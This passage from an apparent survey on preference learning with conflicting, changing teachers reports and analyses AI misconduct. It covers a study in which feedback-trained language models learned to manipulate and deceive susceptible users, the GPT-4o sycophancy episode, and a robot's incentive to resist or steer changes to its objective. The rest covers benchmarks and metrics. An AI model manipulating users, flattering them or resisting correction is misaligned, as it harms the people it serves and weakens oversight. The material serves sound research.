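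The household robot example shows that ParetoUD can be too permissive as well as too cautious. Suppose an undone chore is worth 0 to B. Fast is worth 3.8 by B's old weights and 7.4 by the later weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on gentleness. Gentle is worth 7.8 by the old weights and 5.4 by the later ones. Both policies are better than inaction by either set of weights, and neither policy is better than the other by both sets. ParetoUD therefore allows Fast, even if the fast work causes B's weights to change. It protects B from a robot that is worse than no robot, but a useful robot can easily meet that standard.

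Banning all influence would also rule out much that people want. Teaching and therapy, for example, are supposed to change how people think. If the robot tells B that the household now has plastic glasses, B may accept faster work, but a robot forbidden to change B's judgements could not tell B about the glasses.

Carroll and colleagues mention a possible solution for beliefs, which is to judge each step as the person would if they had accurate beliefs. The robot would then gain nothing by lying about the glasses, and it could tell the truth freely. This doesn't help with tastes and habits, because no fact determines how much B should care about speed. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such questions.

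### Language models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training would teach a model harmful ways to win approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these examples, then repeated the process with the new version.

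| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A risky action that they went on to enjoy | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

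Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, and also when the researchers used Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In another test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and still behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its input included a profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as easily led, so it could gain reward from them while losing little from the others. If it had treated all users alike, harmful encouragement would have increased its total reward only if the gain from each susceptible user was more than 49 times the loss from each of the others.

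In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the model could identify them from a difference in favourite colour, even if the profile didn't mention gullibility. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

These results complicate the case for recording who gave each answer, because a policy that receives this information can tailor its behaviour to each teacher's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues consider paid annotators harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about them. Giving the teacher's identity only to the reward model would limit the danger, but the policy could then not personalise its behaviour.

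The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, after this filtering the model stopped lying about success but learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. Adding safety data improved scores on these tests but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy setting.

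The study shows that training can lead a model to find exploitable feedback and target the people who give it. It does not show how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm and the booking tool always failed. They call the result "feedback gaming" rather than a change in preferences, since the model mostly exploited the users' existing standards. The experiments did not test the gradual influence in Bob's example. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour significantly.

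### The GPT-4o update

Real users encountered a related problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

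OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 6 points from the primary signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 4 and 8. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 6 − w and the flattering one 4 + 4w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4, even though the points from each signal stay the same.

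OpenAI's pre-release checks did not prevent it. The automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. The user trials relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn high ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

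This is evidence that approval can reward the wrong behaviour, and it is stronger than evidence from a simulation because the users were real. The explanation is less certain, because it is OpenAI's own early assessment and OpenAI did not report removing each change separately to measure its effect. The account also does not show that the model changed what anybody wanted.

### Resisting a new objective

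An agent may also have a reason to stop people from changing its objective. If the robot's goal is to satisfy B's old weights, it will score any new goal by those weights. Once it accepts B's new answers, it will switch to Fast, and its score under the old weights will fall from 7.8 to 3.8. Ignoring B, or persuading B to change back, therefore earns the robot 4.0 more points per task under the old weights. The grid-world agent that avoided both parents had a similar incentive, since an answer would have replaced an easy objective with a harder one.

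One proposed solution is to make the robot uncertain about its reward, so that it treats B's answer as information. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to B still having the old weights and 40% to B having the new ones. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is Gentle, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 7.8 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 6.84. If it asks and B answers correctly, its expected utility is 0.6 × 7.8 + 0.4 × 7.4 = 7.64, so accepting correction is now worth 0.8 to the robot.

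That benefit disappears if the robot becomes certain, even of the wrong thing. Uncertainty also doesn't remove the robot's incentive to steer B. A robot that defines the right reward as B's eventual answer can accept that answer and still try to influence it beforehand.

Another proposal is to make the agent indifferent to the change by giving it exactly as much reward as it would lose. Here the robot would receive 4.0 points per task after B changes its objective. Giving it 5.0 points would create a reason to provoke the change, and giving it 3.0 would leave it a reason to resist. An indifferent robot also has no reason to help people correct it. If B's feedback button breaks, the robot gains nothing by reporting the fault.

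## How are these methods tested, and what do the tests leave out?

An experimenter can't show that an agent followed a teacher's change of mind, or caused it, without knowing what the teacher wants at every moment. Nobody knows this for certain about a person, so most experiments use scripted teachers, whose rewards the experimenter chooses. Scripts also answer thousands of questions at almost no cost, so researchers can repeat each experiment many times.

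### Building an imperfect teacher

A scripted teacher that always picks the better clip makes learning unrealistically easy. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six types of scripted teacher.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Works out the right answer, then reverses it 10% of the time |
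| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Undecided | Calls it a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip |

Each of the five imperfect teachers differs from the perfect one in only one way, so a drop in performance can be traced to that difference. The short-sighted teacher, for example, bases about 65% of its judgement of a 50-step clip on the last ten steps.

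Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when every answer was correct but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On a task with a four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one, possibly because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips makes a tiny difference look like a real preference.

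The stochastic teacher's reliability depends on the length of the clips, because β multiplies the total reward. If one clip earns 0.02 more reward per step, a teacher with β = 1 picks it 55% of the time when the clips last 10 steps, 73% at 50 steps and 98% at 200. A person might find the longest clips the hardest to judge.

Adikari and colleagues asked each teacher 300 questions and found that 50-step clips led to better final results than shorter ones. They conclude that the amount of behaviour in each question matters more than which clips the learner selects. But their scripted teacher adds up 50 rewards without effort or error, so we can't tell from this experiment what clip length is best for people.

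### Setting conflict and drift

Experimenters create conflict between teachers by making their weights differ more, as in LEMUR's tests. Adikari and colleagues also tested teachers who largely agreed, and LEMUR still performed nearly as well as the oracle, so using separate reward models does little harm to performance when there is no conflict.

But the distance between weights is a poor measure of disagreement because it ignores the scale of the objectives. A and the original B rank Fast, Middle and Gentle in opposite orders. If the simulation recorded speed in units a tenth as large, the three policies would score 110, 60 and 30 for speed. With the same weights, A and B would then both rank Fast first and Gentle last. A better measure is the share of clip pairs on which the teachers choose differently.

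Experimenters create drift by changing the scripted weights on a schedule or altering recorded human ratings. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy replace each rating r with r_max + r_min − r. If the highest and lowest ratings are 0.9 and 0.3, a rating of 0.8 becomes 0.4.

The schedule of preference changes can affect an agent's score even if the agent adapts no better. Bui and Huynh varied the drift rate from 0.05 to 0.40. Both of their measures of performance during drift were highest at the fastest rate on the two-objective cheetah task, but lowest at that rate on the four-objective ant task. In their model, the preference weights repeatedly move a fraction ρ (the drift rate) of the way towards a random target, so a higher rate also makes the weights more extreme. The weights' long-run spread is proportional to √(ρ/(2 − ρ)), which is about three times as large at 0.40 as at 0.05.

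Teachers with extreme weights are often easier to satisfy. From the household robot's three policies, a teacher who weights speed and gentleness equally can get at most 6.5, while A can get 9.2 and B with its original weights can get 7.8. Each schedule therefore needs to be compared with its own oracle.

### A test with two teachers and one change

A simulated version of the household robot could test a learner's response to conflict, an abrupt change and label noise together:

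1. Teacher A weights speed at 0.8 and gentleness at 0.2 throughout. Teacher B starts with 0.2 and 0.8, then switches to 0.6 and 0.4.
2. Each teacher picks the clip with the higher utility, and the script reverses a random 10% of the answers.
3. Each teacher answers 2,000 questions over a million steps of training, including some repeats.
4. B switches at a random moment in the middle half of training. The moment differs from run to run, and the learner gets no notice of it.
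5. The robot works for A and B in turn and knows whom it is serving.

A learner could pass this test by forgetting everything regularly, so the experiment also needs runs in which something else happens at that moment.

| Event | What the learner should do |
|---|---|
| B's weights change | Replace B's old answers with the new ones |
| Nothing | Keep all the answers |
| B starts to answer at random | Keep B's old answers and ignore the new ones |
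| Plastic glasses replace real ones | Keep both teachers' weights and relearn the gentleness scores |

The baselines should include a random policy, a pooled reward model, and separate models for teachers A and B that use either all past answers or a sliding window. Another baseline should restart B's model exactly when B's utilities change. The gap between this baseline and the tested method measures how much performance the tested method loses by having to detect the change. The oracle has to use B's new utilities after the switch.

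Ablations then remove one component at a time, such as teacher identifiers, timestamps, relabelling or extra exploration. Adding components one by one is harder to interpret, because each component's measured gain depends on the order. In PEARL's test with half of the users changed, updating the model online added 6.0 points, fixed exploration 0.9, exploration that depends on prediction errors 0.6 and selective forgetting 2.5. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy explain that the error-based exploration mainly helps selective forgetting to work, so the 0.6 points understate its value.

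### Return between random and oracle

Raw returns are hard to compare because each teacher's utility has its own scale. Adikari and colleagues use

normalised return = (R − R_random) / (R_oracle − R_random),

which is 0 for a random policy and 1 for the oracle. Suppose a random policy is worth 1.0 to B. After B's change, the best policy is worth 7.4 and Gentle is worth 5.4. A robot that ignores the change and keeps using Gentle therefore has a normalised return of 4.4/6.4 = 0.69.

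B-Pref divides a method's return by the oracle's without first subtracting the random return from both, which can make weak results look strong. In PEARL's test with half of the users changed, random choices averaged 0.542, PEARL 0.641 and the best possible choices 0.875. Dividing by the best possible average gives 73% for PEARL and 62% for random choices. Subtracting the random average first gives PEARL a normalised return of 0.30.

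On MO-Cheetah at the standard level of conflict, LEMUR slightly outperformed an oracle with the same training budget, so the oracle isn't always an upper limit.

Averaging over runs can also hide failures to adapt. Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean over ten runs, which reduces the influence of lucky runs by leaving out the best and worst quarters. If an agent scores 0.9 in eight runs and 0.1 in the two where it fails to adapt, the ordinary mean is 0.74 but the interquartile mean is 0.9.

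### Hypervolume and sparsity

If a method produces a set of policies, each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its returns for the teachers. With two teachers, each policy and a fixed reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

Under B's original weights, Fast is at (9.2, 3.8) and Gentle is at (4.2, 7.8). With the reference point at (0, 0), their rectangles have areas of 34.96 and 32.76 and overlap by 15.96, so the hypervolume is 51.76. Adding Middle at (6.0, 6.0) raises it to 55.72.

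Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies:

sparsity = (sum of squared gaps, over all teachers) / (number of policies − 1).

For Fast and Gentle, the gaps are 5.0 for A and 4.0 for B, so sparsity is 25 + 16 = 41. Adding Middle lowers it to (1.8² + 3.2² + 2.2² + 1.8²)/2 = 10.8.

Neither measure shows whether a learner has adapted. After B's change, Fast is worth 7.4 to B, so the hypervolume of the same three policies rises by 22% to 68.08, although the robot has learned nothing. Hypervolume also measures the policies available to the robot, so it stays the same even if the robot keeps choosing the wrong one.

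### Recovery and forgetting

Recovery time is the number of steps from the change until the changed teacher's normalised return reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and stays there. Runs that never recover have no recovery time, so researchers should report their share separately. Leaving them out would make an agent that often fails to recover look fast.

A method can have a higher average return than another and still recover more slowly after a change. The table shows invented learning curves for B, with an evaluation every 10,000 steps and a change just after the fifth evaluation. The Steady method uses a long history of answers. The Quick method uses a short one, so it makes more errors when nothing changes.

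| Method | Evaluations 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.98 each | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.909 |
| Quick | 0.91 each | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.897 |

Steady has the higher average but takes 40,000 steps to reach 0.9, twice as long as Quick. If the change had come after three evaluations, with five more to follow, Quick would have had the higher average as well as the faster recovery. Which method recovers first also depends on the threshold. At 0.95, Steady recovers after 50,000 steps and Quick never does. Experimenters should therefore choose the threshold in advance and publish the whole curve.

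Forgetting is the loss of something a teacher still wants. One way to measure it is

forgetting = accuracy on A's comparisons before B's change − accuracy afterwards,

using comparisons that the learner never trained on. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, forgetting is 6 points. If it also falls by 2 points in runs where B doesn't change, only 4 of those points are due to adapting to B.

A's return is a less reliable measure when A and B share a policy. A maximin robot first uses Middle, which gives A a return of 6.0. After B changes, it should switch to Fast, which gives A 9.2. B's change therefore raises A's return even if the learner now predicts A's preferences less well.

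### Does the learned reward match the true one?

An agent can behave well for a while with a poor reward model, so researchers also compare learned rewards with true ones. Rewards from comparisons have no fixed zero or scale, which makes the ranking the natural thing to check. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Suppose the learner has a perfect model of the original B, who ranks Gentle first, Middle second and Fast third. The new B ranks them the other way round, so the differences are 2, 0 and 2, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. The same model would score +1 against B's old preferences, so a drift experiment has to specify which preferences it uses.

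Adikari and colleagues calculate this correlation over individual states. But an agent chooses between whole courses of behaviour, and small errors at each step can add up to a wrong ranking. They therefore also use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares rankings of whole runs by their discounted returns, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

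The trajectory coefficient is Kendall's τ, in the version without ties. It can disagree with the rank correlation over states. On MO-Hopper, LEMUR's reward models had a higher rank correlation than FPbRL's (0.95 against 0.65) but a lower trajectory coefficient (0.86 against 0.93). The difference in the trajectory coefficient may not mean much. If each of LEMUR's six policies contributes one run, there are only 15 pairs of runs, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.87.

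A learned reward can also match the teacher's feedback in training and fail in other environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards equally plausible. For example, if a robot breaks glasses whenever it hurries, the same feedback could mean "work slowly" or "don't break anything". If the glasses are plastic, the robot can hurry without breaking them, so the two rules recommend different behaviour. Larian and colleagues therefore measure the agent's losses in environments that the teacher didn't use. Their tests have one teacher with fixed preferences, but the same check would help a multi-teacher learner avoid mistaking a change in the environment for a change in preferences.

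### What scripted teachers leave out

Scripted teachers are a weak test mainly because they often follow the same formula the learner assumes. If both use the Bradley-Terry model with a shared reward, success shows that the learner can recover the parameters of a correct model, but not what happens when people reward improvement, use the praise button to give advice, or become more generous over a session.

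Scripted mistakes are also unusually easy to handle. The mistaken teacher's errors are independent, so asking the same question again exposes them, whereas a person may repeat the same mistake. The scripted error rate may also be too low. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that 20–40% of the comparisons in modern language-model datasets may be wrong or inconsistent, compared with 10% in B-Pref and up to 15% in LEMUR's tests. The human and scripted figures aren't fully comparable, because some of the inconsistency in human data is real disagreement.

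The timing of changes is often too predictable. The goal in Mesto and Cruz's experiments and the weights in BECON both changed at regular intervals, and the agents received information about each change. An agent could handle a regular schedule by using a clock, without detecting change at all. Random change points, and runs without any change, would prevent an agent from relying on the schedule.

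Trials with people are small and often use the researchers as teachers, as in LEMUR's human trial and COACH's robot experiment. LEMUR's teachers also followed instructions about what to prefer, so the trial tested human labelling but not people's own preferences.

Instructions could still help researchers study change. An experimenter could recruit independent participants, ask them to prefer fast movement, and then tell them at a random moment to prefer calm movement. This would combine human mistakes with a known change. It wouldn't reproduce gradual drift or a change that a participant fails to notice, but it would be a harder test than a script.

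### Which preferences should decide the score?

Most drift experiments judge an agent by the teacher's new preferences. This makes sense if the change is B's own, but when the change is in dispute, it assumes that the new preferences are the right standard. Suppose B's weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4 because the robot has worn B down by always working fast. Fast then beats Gentle by 2.0 under the new weights, but loses by 4.0 under the old ones. Dynamic regret uses the teacher's current preferences, so it would count the robot's behaviour after the shift as a success.

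Most of these tests can't reveal this problem because their scripted teachers change preferences on a schedule, whatever the agent does. An experimenter could instead raise B's weight on speed by 0.01 after every fast task and compare the results with runs in which B's weights follow a fixed schedule. Reporting returns under both the old and new weights would show whether the agent gained by changing B's weights.

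Those two figures still don't show which preference should count. B might have learned that the glasses are plastic, grown used to speed, or started to exaggerate to influence the robot. The experimenter knows the cause because it is in the script, but if B were a real person, the experimenter would have to ask B about the change and decide how much weight to give the answer, which the robot may have influenced.

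### Data from people

To track a real person's preferences over time, researchers need records of who gave each answer and when. They also need to repeat questions, so they can tell a changed preference from a careless answer. Many large datasets lack the necessary records. According to Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, Chatbot Arena has votes from about 200,000 anonymous people but no persistent identifiers. OpenAssistant identifies about 10,000 users, but the typical user contributed fewer than five times. MultiPref, which Cao and colleagues used, identifies its annotators.

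Of the five datasets Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compare, only PRISM combines user identifiers, a survey of each user's preferences, numerical ratings and several responses to the same request. But its 27,151 interactions average only about 18 per person. For the PEARL tests, the researchers kept the 5,011 interactions with four responses and clearly different ratings. This removes near-ties, where people are probably least consistent, although the researchers report that the results also held with looser filters.

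The survey can't replace repeated judgements. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found a weak correlation, at most 0.18, between users' stated priorities and the model's errors after a simulated reversal.

Two studies of moral judgement come closer to measuring change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Only the order of presentation varied. The paper warns that unstable answers could leave an AI tool misaligned with the people whose judgements it learned from.

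*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also uses choices between kidney patients, made in up to five sessions, up to three days apart. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

Repeating questions both within and between sessions makes it possible to estimate how many preferences have reversed. Let a be the rate at which people agree with themselves within a session and b the rate between sessions. If mistakes are independent and equally common throughout, the share of preferences that have reversed is

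c = (a − b) / (2a − 1).

If the rates were 90% and 82%, for example, c would be 0.08/0.8 = 10%. Memory can distort this estimate, because people who remember their first answer will look more consistent within a session. The study took steps to prevent participants from recognising repeated scenarios.

Both studies cover about two weeks at most and concern kidney allocation rather than an AI system's behaviour. Cobot collected rewards from identified users for five months, but satisfied users often stopped responding. A study of drift over months would need to keep asking the same people the same questions, including those who are satisfied.

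### How close do existing tests come?

The table compares four of the set-ups by the features that a test of changing, conflicting teachers needs.

| Test | Teachers who disagree | Preferences that change | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref | None, one teacher at a time | No | Scripted, several types |
| LEMUR | Two to four scripted teachers | No | Up to 15% of answers reversed |
| BECON | None, one set of weights at a time | Yes, on a regular schedule | Noise in the stated weights |
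| PEARL on PRISM | 1,500 people | Yes, researchers reversed some users' ratings | People's own inconsistencies |

None of the four tests requires one agent to settle a conflict between teachers while one of those teachers is changing. PEARL's test comes closest because it uses a public dataset and combines many people, real disagreement and simulated drift. But the system chooses a separate response for each person, so it never has to find a compromise. It also chooses among recorded responses, whereas a robot has to learn new behaviour.
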